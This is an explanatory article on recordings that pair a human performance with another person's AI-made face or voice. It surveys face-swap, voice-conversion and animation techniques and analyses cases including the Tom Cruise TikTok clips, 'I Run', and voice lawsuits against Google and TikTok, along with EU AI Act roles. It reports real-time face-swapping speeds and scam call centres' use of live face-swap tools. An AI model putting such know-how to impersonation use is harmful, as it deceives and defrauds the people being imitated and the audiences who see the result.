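# Responsibility and disclosure when a human performance carries someone else's AI-made face or voice

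## How a human performance is given another person's face or voice

A hybrid recording is audio or video that combines one person's real performance or writing with another person's AI-made face or voice. Software replaces the first person's face or voice with the second person's, a step called identity transfer. The performer is the person whose acting, singing or speech drives the recording, and the person imitated is the one whose face or voice the audience recognises. Film studios, advertisers, satirists, live streamers and fraudsters all make hybrid recordings. Most people would call them deepfakes, but that word also covers fakes with no performer.

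One of the best-documented examples is a video that appears to show Tom Cruise practising his golf swing. In late February 2021 an anonymous TikTok account called @deeptomcruise posted it with two other clips, and the three drew more than 11 million views. Kahn (2021), in *Deepfake master behind those viral Tom Cruise videos*, traced the face to Chris Umé, a Belgian visual effects artist. The body, voice, cadence and mannerisms are those of Miles Fisher, an actor who impersonates Cruise. Umé's software made the face, but at certain moments, particularly during the golf swing, viewers see Fisher's own face, and Umé thought they could not easily tell.

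Experts had trouble too. Hany Farid, a video forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, mistook the synthetic mouth for the actor's own. Online commentators noted that the clips got past commercial detection software, although analysts who examined them by hand found flaws.

### What each technique takes, and from whom

Face swapping, voice conversion and performance-driven animation all transfer a real performance to another person's face or voice. A text-to-speech clone, a synthetic copy of a person's voice used to read text aloud, needs no performance, and neither does video generated from a prompt alone.

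| Technique | From the performer | From the person imitated | Supplied by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Body, movement, expression, gaze, lighting, setting | The identity of the face | How that face looks at each angle |
| Voice conversion | Words and timing, usually melody | The sound of the voice; in some systems accent and emotion | Fine acoustic detail |
| Performance-driven animation | Movement of face, hands and body | The whole appearance, from a picture | Unseen angles, sometimes a new camera position |
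| Text-to-speech clone | Nothing (a writer supplies the words) | The sound of the voice | Timing, emphasis, melody |
| Prompt-only video | Nothing (someone writes the prompt) | The likeness, as the model absorbed it in training | Movement, expression, setting |

A face swap starts with the performer's video and a picture of the person being imitated. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent design. The software marks out the region around the performer's face, fills it with random noise and removes the noise in steps until a new face appears. At each step it uses the picture to guide the face's identity and the performer's own frames to guide its expression, head position, gaze and lighting. It then blends the new face into the original video and leaves the rest of the frame unchanged.

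Nobody has footage of two people giving exactly the same performance, so the developers made matched pairs of videos to train the system. They took genuine video of one person, used an older face swapper to put a second person's face on it, and trained the new system to recover the original video from the altered one, using a photograph of the first person. Because the system learns to reproduce genuine footage, it does not learn to copy the older tool's flaws.

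Luo and colleagues also measured how much of a face video is identity. They took 64 real videos and made several swapped versions of each, with source faces that ranged from the same person to someone quite unlike them. A score for identity similarity varied by more than 0.75 across these versions, but the numerical difference between the original and altered face regions, in the compressed form that the software works on, varied by less than 0.05. Slightly blurring the original produced a difference of about 0.15. Most of what a moving face contains is expression, pose and lighting, all of which still come from the performer. Ordinary training barely penalises a system for getting the identity wrong, so the developers added a face-recognition network that scores the output during training on how closely it matches the person imitated.

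Voice conversion does roughly the same for sound, though systems differ considerably in how much of the performer they keep. *StyleStream 2.0* (Liu, Lee and Anumanchipalli, 2026) uses two networks. The first reduces the performer's speech to a stream of features that carries the words. Its developers trained it to predict written characters through a codebook of just 45 entries, which leaves little room for information about who is speaking. The second network rebuilds speech from that stream and a compact description of the imitated person's voice, derived from a sample recording. The stream runs at 50 steps a second in parallel with the new audio, so the output keeps the performer's timing.

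Most voice conversion changes only timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people singing the same note. StyleStream 2.0 also replaces accent and emotion, so listeners may not hear the performer's anger. Even systems designed to keep the performer's delivery can lose it. Methods that remove the performer's identity most thoroughly also tend to discard rhythm and intonation, according to *Zero-VC* (2026), while at least one gentler method lets some of the performer's own timbre through. Speech changes from moment to moment, but most systems add the new voice's identity as a single fixed profile, as Quamer, Tseng and colleagues (2026) note in *TVTSyn*. Their design lets the timbre vary slightly with what the performer is saying. Whether it is true that "the performance is human" in a converted voice therefore depends on the tool. This also applies to singing, as in the 2025 dance track "I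 Run", for which software turned a male songwriter's vocal into a female voice that many listeners took for Jorja Smith's.

In performance-driven animation, a driving video supplies only the movement and a still picture supplies the appearance, so the software has to separate how the performer moves from what they look like. *Wan-Animate-2* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Alibaba, reviews the main approaches. Extracting a skeleton from the driving video works until the performer's body differs too much in shape from that of the person in the picture, which causes errors and makes the likeness drift. The *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (2026) describes the same drift in earlier tools. Compressing the movement into a learned code avoids the skeleton but loses subtle expressions and intricate hand movements. The Alibaba system feeds the driving video straight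 into the generator, and reduces computation by matching each moment of the output only with the same moment of the performance. It also accepts written instructions about camera angle, so the framing can differ from that of the driving video.

Park, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Motion Embeddings for Feed-forward Unified Human Animation*, represent a performer's movement as a learned code. Training moves the code for a frame of the performer closer to the code for a bare drawing of the same pose, and further from the code for the same performer in a different pose. The code therefore captures only movement, not appearance, so one performer can drive any number of likenesses. Complex's *AI-Generated ‘Stranger Things’ Deepfake Videos of the Cast on Zoom Call* covers a clip in which one man's expressions and gestures appear on the faces and bodies of Millie Bobby Brown, Noah Schnapp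 and other members of the cast.

A text-to-speech voice clone is generated from text, so it does not carry over anyone's vocal performance. In *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, the philosophers Flattery and Miller (2024) call the performer whose likeness disappears the "faked-out" person, and note that audio made without a source recording has no such person. A human may still write the whole script, and a well-judged script can account for most of the deception, but the words are then the only part of the recording that comes from a person.

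Software can instead invent the movement in a video from a prompt alone, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a clip was made that way. In February 2026 the Irish filmmaker Ruairí Robinson posted a 15-second video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. He said it came from a two-line prompt in Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) gave the same account. Kotaku reported that Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in visual effects, then said he had found green-screen footage on Seedance's own website of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. He also pointed out that none of the punches land, which makes sense for stunt performers but not for generated figures. The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* sided with Peterson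 but could not find the footage on the site, and No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* had already reported that the clip was not made by pasting faces onto stuntmen. The question is still open, but if Peterson is right, the clip is a hybrid recording whose performers Robinson's post did not mention.

### From two months of training to a live call

Umé and Fisher's collaboration began with a video that Fisher made in August 2019, in which he played Cruise announcing a mock run for president. Umé put a synthetic Cruise face on it and posted the result next to the original. According to Kahn, Umé tried to reach Fisher for permission and heard nothing back. A year later, Fisher contacted him. They made a sequel, which went online in January 2021 and credited both men. They then filmed four clips to promote Fisher's podcast, and three of those became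 the TikTok videos.

Umé trained DeepFaceLab, a free software program, on 13,000 images of Cruise and then on another 5,000 to 6,000. The program uses two neural networks, one that generates fake images of the person and one that is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Training took about two months. Each clip then took two or three days, plus 24 hours of retouching by hand where the eyes or hair looked wrong. Michigan Public (2021) cites him as saying that each clip was the product of weeks of work, which is about right if one counts a share of the training. He told Kahn that ordinary consumers could not do what he did, and that he could not have done it for someone with far fewer pictures in circulation.

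Imitating a face no longer requires much footage of the person, and both faces and voices can now be changed live. Luo and colleagues' system needs only one picture of the person imitated, because they trained it in advance on a thousand hours of footage of other people. It swaps faces at 20 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card and stays stable for up to ten minutes. Park and colleagues' system animates a face or a whole body at up to 38.9 frames a second on the same card, and Alibaba has a real-time version of its animation system intended for live-streaming hosts. For voices, Liu and colleagues report a delay of about half a second on consumer hardware, and Quamer and colleagues report one of under 80 milliseconds.

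These are developers' figures, but the tools also work outside the laboratory. In 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter describes a Microsoft Teams call in 2026 in which he saw his own face, including his stubble and eye bags, on a man who looks nothing like him. The man was using a gaming laptop and a product called Haotian AI. The face swap stayed convincing when he pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin. According to Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025), scam call centres already use the product for "AI models", people who take video calls with someone else's face.

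### Why "AI-generated" and "authentic" both fall short

Umé said he could not have made the Cruise videos believable without Fisher, an impressionist who resembled Cruise and could imitate his voice and mannerisms. Most of what makes a hybrid recording persuasive comes from the human performance, while the AI supplies the false identity. Calling the golf clip "AI-generated" therefore overlooks nearly everything that made it convincing, though it would be worse to call the clip "authentic" because a real man swung the golf club.

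The parts of such a performance can also differ in how true they are. In 2020 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a video of President Nixon announcing that the Apollo 11 astronauts would not come home. Lalla, Mitrani and Harned (2022) explain in *Artificial intelligence* that the speech was genuine. Nixon's staff had it ready in 1969 in case of disaster, but he never had to give it. For the video, an actor performed the speech and software altered both picture and sound. Lalla and colleagues also describe an HBO documentary about LGBTQ+ activists in hiding, whose faces the film-makers covered with those of activists in safer countries. The words and emotion in the documentary are true, and the false faces protect the people speaking.

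The label "made with AI" seems to be enough for a viewer who only wants to know whether Cruise really did these things. It doesn't settle who should have sought permission, who deserves credit or pay, or who is at fault. It also encourages people to think a clip is less of a problem if humans performed in it. Peterson's findings led some commentators to dismiss the Cruise and Pitt clip as a con on those grounds, even though it still shows both actors' faces. Any record of how a file was made, such as the signed Content Credentials that some tools attach, needs room for both the human performance and the AI-made face or voice.

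### The parties

Up to six parties contribute to a hybrid recording or have a stake in it, and one person may fill several of these roles.

- The performer acts, sings or speaks. Some performers know exactly what will happen to their work, as Fisher did. Others find out later or never: Flattery and Miller build their main example around an actress who agreed to make one film and knows nothing of the version with another woman's face.
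- The writer supplies the words, and may be the only human contributor to a text-to-speech clone.
- The producer decides to make the recording, chooses whose identity to use and usually publishes it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a producer who uses an AI system professionally and under their own authority will normally be a "deployer".
- The person imitated contributes a face or a voice, often without knowing it. Lalla and colleagues call this the "wrapper" around the underlying performance.
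- The provider develops the AI system and offers it under its own name, as ByteDance does with Seedance.
- The platform, such as TikTok or X, carries the recording to its audience.

The person imitated has a legal claim that the others do not. The right of publicity is a person's right to control commercial use of their name, their likeness and, in many places, their voice. In the United States it is mostly a matter of state law, so its reach varies. Lalla and colleagues advise that anyone using a celebrity's likeness in this way will probably need consent, unless an exception applies, such as protection for parody as free speech. The right does not depend on who did the acting, so even if Fisher agreed to everything Umé did with Fisher's performance, that would not cover the use of Cruise's face.

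Any hybrid recording raises the questions of whether the person imitated authorised the use of their identity, whether anyone told the audience, and who is responsible if it does harm. Kahn reports that Umé sought the performer's permission for his first attempt, but does not mention him approaching Cruise. The account's name strongly hinted that the clips were fake, but its owners were anonymous, and viewers spent days trying to work out who had made them and how. The question of harm hardly arose with a clip of a golf swing, but it did with an early 2022 video that appeared to show President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. Flattery and Miller presume that an actor stood at the podium and gave the speech. If so, those who might be responsible include the writer of the speech, the actor, and whoever put Zelensky's face on it.

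## Listing who contributed what and who was in control

Whether a hybrid recording needed permission or a label depends on what people did to make it, and most of that can't be seen in the finished clip. A practical way to find out is to break the recording into seven contributions and write down who made each one.

- **Script:** the words, and in a song the melody.
- **Performance:** the acting, singing or speech that drives the recording.
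- **Choice of identity:** the decision that the result should look or sound like a particular person, or the decision to carry on once it did.
- **Source recordings:** pictures or audio of the person imitated, whether someone uploaded them for this job or the tool's developer trained on them earlier.
- **Conversion tool:** the software that performs the identity transfer, with the prompts and settings that steer it.
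- **Editing:** cutting, mixing and retouching.
- **Publication:** the title, caption, hashtags, credits and label, and the choice of where to post.

For each contribution, the list should record who decided it, who knew that the recording imitated a real person, who could have stopped it, and who gained from it, whether in money, publicity or followers. The answers often differ between contributions. An actor may have decided everything about the performance without knowing about the face that replaced theirs, and a platform that had no part in making a clip can still take it down. Where nobody knows the answer, the list should have "unknown", and where two people disagree, it should include both accounts and the evidence that would settle the matter.

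### "I Run"

Haven is a British dance duo of producers Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue, who also records as Waypoint. Their song "I Run" spread quickly on TikTok in October 2025, and many listeners thought its uncredited female singer was the R&B singer Jorja Smith. Smith said on TikTok that it was not her. The major streaming services removed the song on 14 November (Beck, 2025, *The music industry is getting used to AI*), and Spotify said the song had broken its impersonation policy. The body that compiles the UK singles chart suspended the track, according to a statement printed in The Music, and Billboard kept it off its main US chart. A week after the removal, Haven released a new version sung by Kaitlin Aragon. Smith's label, FAMM, then published a statement on Instagram demanding a share of the royalties.

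Neither side denies that the "AI clone" had a human performer. Walker says he sang the original vocal and transformed it with Suno, an AI music generator, and FAMM complains that he used AI to make his voice sound like Smith's. Haven also doesn't deny making use of the resemblance. It put the hashtag #JorjaSmith on its TikTok videos, and The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025) quotes Haven's spokesperson defending this: "It was more so just embracing that it does sound like her."

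They disagree about whether anyone meant to imitate Smith. Haven says the prompt asked for "soulful vocal samples" and named no artist. Complete Music Update lists three possibilities: Walker steered Suno towards her sound, the words "soulful" and "female" led Suno to produce something like her voice, or the likeness is a coincidence. Walker's saved prompts would help a lot in testing the first. Only Suno could say much about the second. The company admits training on copyrighted music, which it defends as fair use, and the major record labels have sued it over this. But NME notes that nobody outside the company knows whether Smith's songs were in the data. A request for "samples" sounds more like asking for new singing than converting an existing vocal, so it is hard to tell how much of Walker's delivery survived.

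The authorship of the song is also disputed. Walker and Donaghue maintain that they wrote and produced it, and they showed Billboard videos of their original computer files, Savage reports in *Jorja Smith's record label hits out at 'AI clone' song*. Walker also posted what appears to be the original vocal stem, the separate track that holds only the singing, according to Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'*. The stem is good evidence that he sang, but weaker evidence of where the tune came from. FAMM suspects that AI helped to write the words and melody. It says that if it can establish this and wins a share of the song, it will divide that share among Smith's co-writers according to how much of her catalogue each of them wrote. FAMM reasons that an AI that helped to write "I Run" would have learned from Smith's catalogue. But a general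 music generator learns from many artists, so its help with a melody would not show that the melody owed anything to Smith.

Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track* reports FAMM's allegations that the song was released through four distributors to get round the usual takedown procedures, and that Haven's team relied on public confusion to market it. According to FAMM's statement, quoted in Stereogum's *Jorja Smith’s Label Seeking Royalties For Viral AI Song*, Haven's representatives didn't mention AI when they asked whether Smith would sing on a remix, although FAMM already suspected it had been used. An early trade report quoted by The Music described the vocal as Walker's own, "run through layers of processing and filtering", which is true but leaves out the AI. Walker has since said that his use of AI "shouldn't be any secret".

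For the original version, the list comes out like this:

| Contribution | Who decided | Who knew of the likeness | Who could have stopped it | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Walker, by his account; FAMM suspects AI helped | Disputed | Walker | Walker, as songwriter |
| Performance | Walker | Disputed | Walker | Haven |
| Choice of identity | Disputed | Disputed | Walker | Haven, through the attention |
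| Source recordings | Suno, if it trained on Smith's music | Unknown | Suno | Suno |
| Conversion tool | Walker | Disputed | Walker; perhaps Suno | Haven and Suno |
| Editing | Walker and Donaghue | Disputed | Walker and Donaghue | Haven |
| Publication | Haven and its labels | Haven | Haven, its labels and distributors, TikTok, streaming services | Haven and its labels |

Most of the "who knew" column is in dispute, except the last line. Even if Walker never steered Suno towards Smith, Haven knew about the resemblance by the time it used her name in a hashtag. According to Complete Music Update, Britain has no general right that protects a person's voice or likeness, but the hashtag gives Smith an argument for "passing off", the legal wrong of misleading customers into thinking that one person's product is another's.

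The list also separates two claims that FAMM combines. FAMM's complaint about the voice concerns the choice of identity and the conversion, but Aragon's singing replaced the converted vocal in the new version. The new version kept the script, which is the subject of FAMM's complaint about the writing. FAMM quotes a Spotify spokesperson as saying the company paid no royalties on the original, so most of the money to be shared must come from the new recording. FAMM's case about the voice is weakest there, and its case about the writing depends on something it has yet to prove. FAMM maintains that both versions infringe Smith's rights.

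The new version still has some of the first one's problem. Haven approached Aragon after her unaccompanied cover of the song drew more than 700,000 likes on TikTok. In *HAVEN. & Kaitlin Aragon on "I Run", Getting To Know Them Better* (Fink, 2026), Aragon describes when she first realised that she could sound exactly like the original vocal. If the original vocal sounded like Smith, a close human copy presumably does too. Replacing the software with a singer removes one entry from the list of contributions, but it doesn't settle the choice of whose voice to sound like.

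Sources disagree about who stopped the song. Beck, relying on Billboard, says the takedown notices came from the Orchard, which distributes FAMM's releases, and two record industry associations, while Complete Music Update attributes them to FAMM itself. CMS's *AI, voice cloning, and the future of music royalties* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, mistakenly describes the Orchard as Smith's label. A list of who did what should record which company acted and on whose behalf, because a distributor and a label may have different rights to assert.

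Haven's version with Aragon reached number nine in the UK and has gone gold there, and David Guetta was among the DJs who remixed it in 2026. Brandon De Oliveira, a co-founder of Haven's label Broke Records, told Beck he was not sure a bigger company had the right to force the change of singer. No court ruling or settlement on FAMM's claim appears to have become public by December 2026.

### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

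The EU's AI Act imposes transparency duties on only some of these people. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain who bears them. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

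A provider, who offers an AI system under their own name even if somebody else built it for them, must make the system mark its output in a machine-readable form. A deployer, who uses a system under their own authority, must label deep fakes. The European Commission takes "authority" to mean responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used, including what happens to the output. A deployer does not need technical control, so a producer who tells a technician which face to use, and for what purpose, can be the deployer.

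This is close to the first of the four questions, applied to the conversion tool. Knowing about the imitation or being able to stop it does not make someone a deployer. When a web designer, animator or journalist uses AI on an employer's instructions and under its control, the employer, not the worker, is the deployer. A company also remains the deployer when contractors or freelancers run the system on its behalf and under its responsibility.

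Under the AI Act, a company that commissions an advertisement but does not decide whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. Neither is a platform or broadcaster that only passes on what others made. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to keep the marks and labels that arrive with a file, and other laws may require more of them, but the Act does not make them liable for a missing label.

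"I Run" came out before these duties applied. Had Haven released it in late 2026, Suno would have been the provider and Walker, who chose the tool and wrote the prompt, the most likely deployer. The labelling duty would have covered him even though he is British, because it reaches deployers outside the EU who foresee that people there will see or hear the result, and posting a deep fake on the open internet is enough. Haven's record labels would count as deployers only if they had a say in the use of AI. Spotify would not count as a provider or deployer, although it was one of the few companies that could end the song's run, and it did. The Act's roles identify who has to label but don't reliably show who can intervene, which is a reason to keep the third question on the list.

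The rule for clients is hard to apply in some cases. Suppose a drinks company asks an agency for an advertisement "with a famous actor's face" and leaves the choice of software to the agency. The company has decided that the film will imitate someone, and it must know that this will take AI. It looks like a deployer under the European Commission's definition because it settled the purpose, but it could argue that it left the "how" to others. A company that asks only for "something funny with a celebrity feel" is in a safer position, and safer still if it never asks how the agency got the result. The test therefore gives clients some reason to stay ignorant. If the list also covers who knew and who gained, it at least includes the client.

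A company that builds its own system and makes deep fakes with it is both provider and deployer. The same is true, in effect, of a company that modifies somebody else's system with new training data and puts the result into service under its own name before using it. The visual effects artist Chris Umé trained a free program on pictures of Tom Cruise to make his TikTok clips. A studio that did the same today under its own brand might take on the provider's duty as well as the deployer's. The Act's exemption for open-source software would not help, because it does not cover the transparency duties.

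### A double, a voice actor and a hobbyist

A hired double who performs a scene so that a studio can add a star's face uses no AI system. The studio is the deployer, even if the double knows about the face swap. The double's role changes if they take part in the decision. Miles Fisher made the Cruise clips with Umé to promote his own podcast, so he set the purpose, and he knew the method was a face swap. If they had made the clips this year, Fisher would look more like a second deployer than a hired performer.

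A freelance voice actor's role depends on the job. An actor who records lines that a studio then converts into another person's voice is in the same position as the double. If the actor runs the conversion software but the studio chooses the voice and approves the result, the actor is still working under the studio's authority, and the studio is the deployer. But an actor who takes an order for "a warm older narrator", decides alone to use a converter, and delivers a file that sounds like a well-known broadcaster is the deployer. The client may simply be a company that commissioned some audio. Freelance work counts as professional however small the fee, so the exemption for personal use does not apply.

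The Act's duties for deployers do not apply to individuals using AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity", so the use must be both personal and non-professional. The European Commission's examples include deep fakes of members of one's own household and deep fakes that an individual makes in a personal capacity and shares on social media. The examples set no limit on how many people may see the result. Someone who puts a politician's face on a friend's dance for fun therefore seems to have no duty under the Act to label it, even if it reaches five million viewers.

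The hobbyist loses the exemption by regularly earning an economic benefit from the activity, or by making the clip as part of a job, trade or freelance business, or on behalf of a professional deployer. A parody account that starts to draw steady advertising income has probably lost the exemption, though it may be hard to say exactly when. The exemption covers only the individual. The software provider must still mark the output, even when it is for personal use, and other laws on privacy or likeness still apply. A television channel that shows a deep fake made by a private person may have to label it under other rules.

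### Whose name goes on it

There is a strong case for always naming a person who is accountable for a hybrid recording. Software cannot consent, pay damages or answer a complaint. Each contribution on the list also traces back to someone who could have acted differently. Even when AI wrote the script, someone asked for it and decided to use it. The person imitated also needs somebody to write to, and for several days the anonymous Cruise account gave its viewers no such contact.

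The AI Act does not go this far. A deployer can be a company, whose individual employees are then not identified, and its duty is to disclose that the content is artificial, which it can do without naming anyone. The European Commission comes closer when it discusses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone, such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. These agents have to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, partly to make clear who is accountable.

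A rule that requires one human name can easily produce the wrong one, because the performer is often the easiest person to trace and may have had the least control. Some people also have good reason to stay unnamed, like the LGBTQ+ people in hiding whose faces were replaced in an HBO documentary. In that case, the film-makers can answer for the film. Confirming that humans were involved also doesn't establish who made the decisions. Walker replied to criticism of "I Run" by saying that the artists behind Haven "are real and human". That was not in much doubt by then, and it doesn't explain how the song came to sound like Smith.

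Control is also often shared, and then no single name is right. In Haven's account, nobody chose Smith at the start. Walker asked for a soulful voice, Suno's model generated one, listeners decided it was Smith's, and Haven then chose to use her name. The European Commission accepts that a deployer may work through "decentralised workflows" or a group of companies, and expects deployers in long production chains to use contracts and similar means to make sure their labels reach the audience. Its description of the deployer's role has no rule for dividing the duty between two people who decide together.

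One test of who was in control is whether the recording would have come out the same if a given person had refused. Without either Umé or Fisher, there would have been no Cruise clips of that quality, so both names belong on them. If an interchangeable double had refused, the studio would have hired another, so the studio's name is the one that matters. The test doesn't settle who was responsible, because a freelancer who knew that a voice was being copied without permission bears some responsibility even if somebody else would have done the job.

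## Deciding whether the result uses a real person's identity

Before deciding who chose the identity in a hybrid recording, one has to decide whether it uses a real person's identity at all. This is clear in the Tom Cruise golf clip, but harder to judge when a voice reminds some listeners of a famous one. Courts in the United States and Japan have mostly asked whether the audience would recognise the person and whether somebody exploited that recognition, usually to sell something or draw a crowd. The NO FAKES bill in the US Congress would similarly cover replicas that are readily identifiable as a particular individual.

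### Hired impersonators

The main American cases are older than AI-made faces and voices. In the mid-1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a television commercial, but her agent said no. The agency had a licence for the song, and it hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. The commercial never named or showed Midler. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the federal appeals court that covers California held that she could sue. The judges reasoned that an advertiser who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product takes something that belongs to the singer. They said they were not outlawing every imitation of a voice in advertising.

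Four years later, in *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, the same court upheld most of an award of more than $2 million to Tom Waits, who refused on principle to make commercials. Frito-Lay had run a radio advertisement for Doritos with a singer who imitated Waits's gravelly voice. The trial judge had told the jury that people who knew Waits's voice had to believe he was singing, not just be reminded of him.

That version of the test is demanding, and other claims don't require it. Viewers recognise the target of a good parody without being fooled. They could tell from the account name @deeptomcruise that the golf clip was probably fake, but the account name itself used Cruise's name. An honest label can therefore prevent deception while the result still uses the person's identity.

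Similar reasoning applies to faces. In 1984 a New York court stopped Christian Dior from running an advertisement that featured Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. Although Reynolds was showing her own face, the judge accepted only that she could use the resemblance elsewhere, not that she could use it in an advertisement to suggest that Onassis had taken part.

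Copyright helps the person imitated much less. In the United States, copyright in a sound recording covers only the sounds on that recording. Anyone with the rights to the song may record it again and copy the original singer as closely as they can. Congress said so in a 1976 report, which Judge Charles Breyer quotes in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). So a producer who hires a sound-alike can comply with copyright law and still be liable for using somebody's identity, which is roughly what happened to Ford's agency.

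### Does it matter that software did the imitating?

Breyer's order came in a lawsuit that David Greene, a former host of *Morning Edition* on the American public radio network NPR, filed against Google in January 2026. The suit concerns NotebookLM, a product that turns a user's documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts. Greene says the male host has his voice. Google moved the case from a California state court to a federal one, arguing that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his broadcasts, which would make it a copyright matter. It also argued that *Midler* was different because a human had done the mimicry in that case.

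Breyer rejected both arguments in July 2026 and sent the case back. Greene's claims, he wrote, were "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor". He read *Midler* as covering imitation of a voice by a person or a machine. He decided only which court should hear the case, but his reasoning would make it hard for a producer to escape liability by arguing that a computer made the sound. That seems right, especially for hybrid recordings such as the Cruise clips, in which Miles Fisher imitated the voice himself and software supplied the face. It would be strange if the law treated only one of those as a use of Cruise's identity.

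The copyright rule also seems to apply to AI-made voices. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a case about AI copies of two voice actors, the court held that copyright does not reach "imperfect mimicry" of a voice even when advanced technology produces it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context*. But the sound-alike rule protects only the new recording. A developer may have copied old recordings to train the software, which can raise a separate copyright question. Samples are also treated differently. Breyer discussed an earlier case in which a singer's voice claim rested entirely on a clip from one of the singer's songs, and copyright law displaced that claim.

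AI changes some of the facts a court has to consider, including whose voice the audience hears. Midler lost on California's publicity statute because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's, but she won under judge-made law. A clone built from a person's own recordings is arguably that person's voice, in which case the statute could apply. Greene has made both kinds of claim, and the statutory one may depend more heavily on whether Google trained on recordings of him.

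Intent is also harder to trace with AI. Ford's agency had to find a singer and tell her what to do, which left witnesses, whereas software can produce a close likeness even if the user never typed the person's name. Imitations are far more common too. *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다* (박, 2026) describes a survey in which a Japanese non-profit counted over 40,000 social media posts that used somebody's voice without permission. The posts had 335 million views in total, and the group estimated the losses at 3 to 4.5 billion yen.

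### Kenjiro Tsuda's case against TikTok

Kenjiro Tsuda is a Japanese voice actor with a deep, mellow baritone, best known for voicing Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Between July 2024 and September 2025, an anonymous TikTok account posted at least 188 videos with a narrator who sounded like him. The account had about 210,000 followers and reportedly earned 500,000 to 750,000 yen a month (around $3,100 to $4,700), according to Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use*. In November 2025, Tsuda sued TikTok's operator in the Tokyo District Court to have the videos deleted.

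The videos were about urban legends and the paranormal, not *Jujutsu Kaisen*. But the account was named "Nanami", and viewers often remarked on how much the narrator sounded like Tsuda, as the Associated Press' *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026) reports. Tsuda's lawyers also submitted an audio analysis that they said showed a resemblance to his distinctive voice. They relied on his publicity rights and Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act, and argued that the uploader wanted viewers to mistake the narrator for Tsuda.

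TikTok's side called the narration a "generic male voice". It also pointed to an outside website where the uploader had said that the AI learned from a friend's voice (V, 2026, *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*). The Associated Press reports a further argument that the voice sounded like Tsuda's but was not his, and that the videos had not hurt his reputation as an actor. These defences are hard to reconcile, because a generic voice shouldn't sound like anyone in particular, and viewers kept naming the same man.

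By May 2026 the account was gone, and TikTok said it no longer held the data. On 30 September the court refused to order the videos deleted because they no longer existed, so Tsuda formally lost.

The presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, still addressed the voice, writing, "The human voice is symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait." In her view, using Tsuda's voice without permission and with an obvious intention to exploit its commercial appeal infringes publicity rights. KAI-YOU's *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却 一方で「声もパブリシティ権の保護対象」と認める* (2026) adds the condition that the voice must have the power to attract customers. Government guidelines had already suggested that publicity rights might cover voices, but no Japanese court had said so before.

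Later courts may give less weight to the court's view on voices, because it dismissed the claim on the ground that the account had closed and did not need that view to reach its result. Press reports also vary in how strongly they state the court's view. News On Japan's *Tokyo Court Recognizes Voice Rights in Landmark AI Ruling* reports that the unauthorised use of a performer's voice to attract an audience "could" violate the right. Tsuda received none of the money that the account had made. Since he had asked for deletion, the uploader could in effect end the dispute by taking the videos down.

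Voice actors like Tsuda face another difficulty, because fans may recognise the character before the actor, and someone else usually owns the rights in the character. 許 (2026), in *嗓音成TikTok搖錢樹！津田健次郎提告TikTok，日本首度認定AI盜聲侵犯肖像權*, notes that the complicated licensing of character voices makes it hard for many voice actors to sue alone. The distinction between character and actor may not matter much in this case, because Nanami sounds like Tsuda to a Japanese audience, so an account that uses the character's name and the actor's sound exploits both.

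### When the company says it hired an actor

TheWrap reports that Greene first heard about the NotebookLM voice from friends who wrote to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google, and that he recognised some of his own verbal tics in it. Mediaite's *NPR Host Sues Google Claiming AI Podcast Tool Stole His Voice* quotes him telling The Washington Post that he was "completely freaked out". Google says the voice comes from a professional actor it hired and paid, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google responds to claim that it stole David Greene’s voice* (2026).

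*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, its objection that Greene's complaint failed as a matter of law. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a claim. Google therefore has to answer the complaint, but nobody has yet decided whether the AI voice is Greene's.

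OpenAI had given much the same explanation two years earlier. In May 2024 Scarlett Johansson, who plays an AI assistant in the film *Her*, said that a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI stopped using the voice, but said that Sky was not an imitation of Johansson and that a different professional actress had recorded it in her own natural speaking voice. Johansson said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked her in 2023 to voice the product and she had declined. On the day OpenAI demonstrated its new voice features, Altman posted only the word "her" on social media. The dispute never produced a court ruling.

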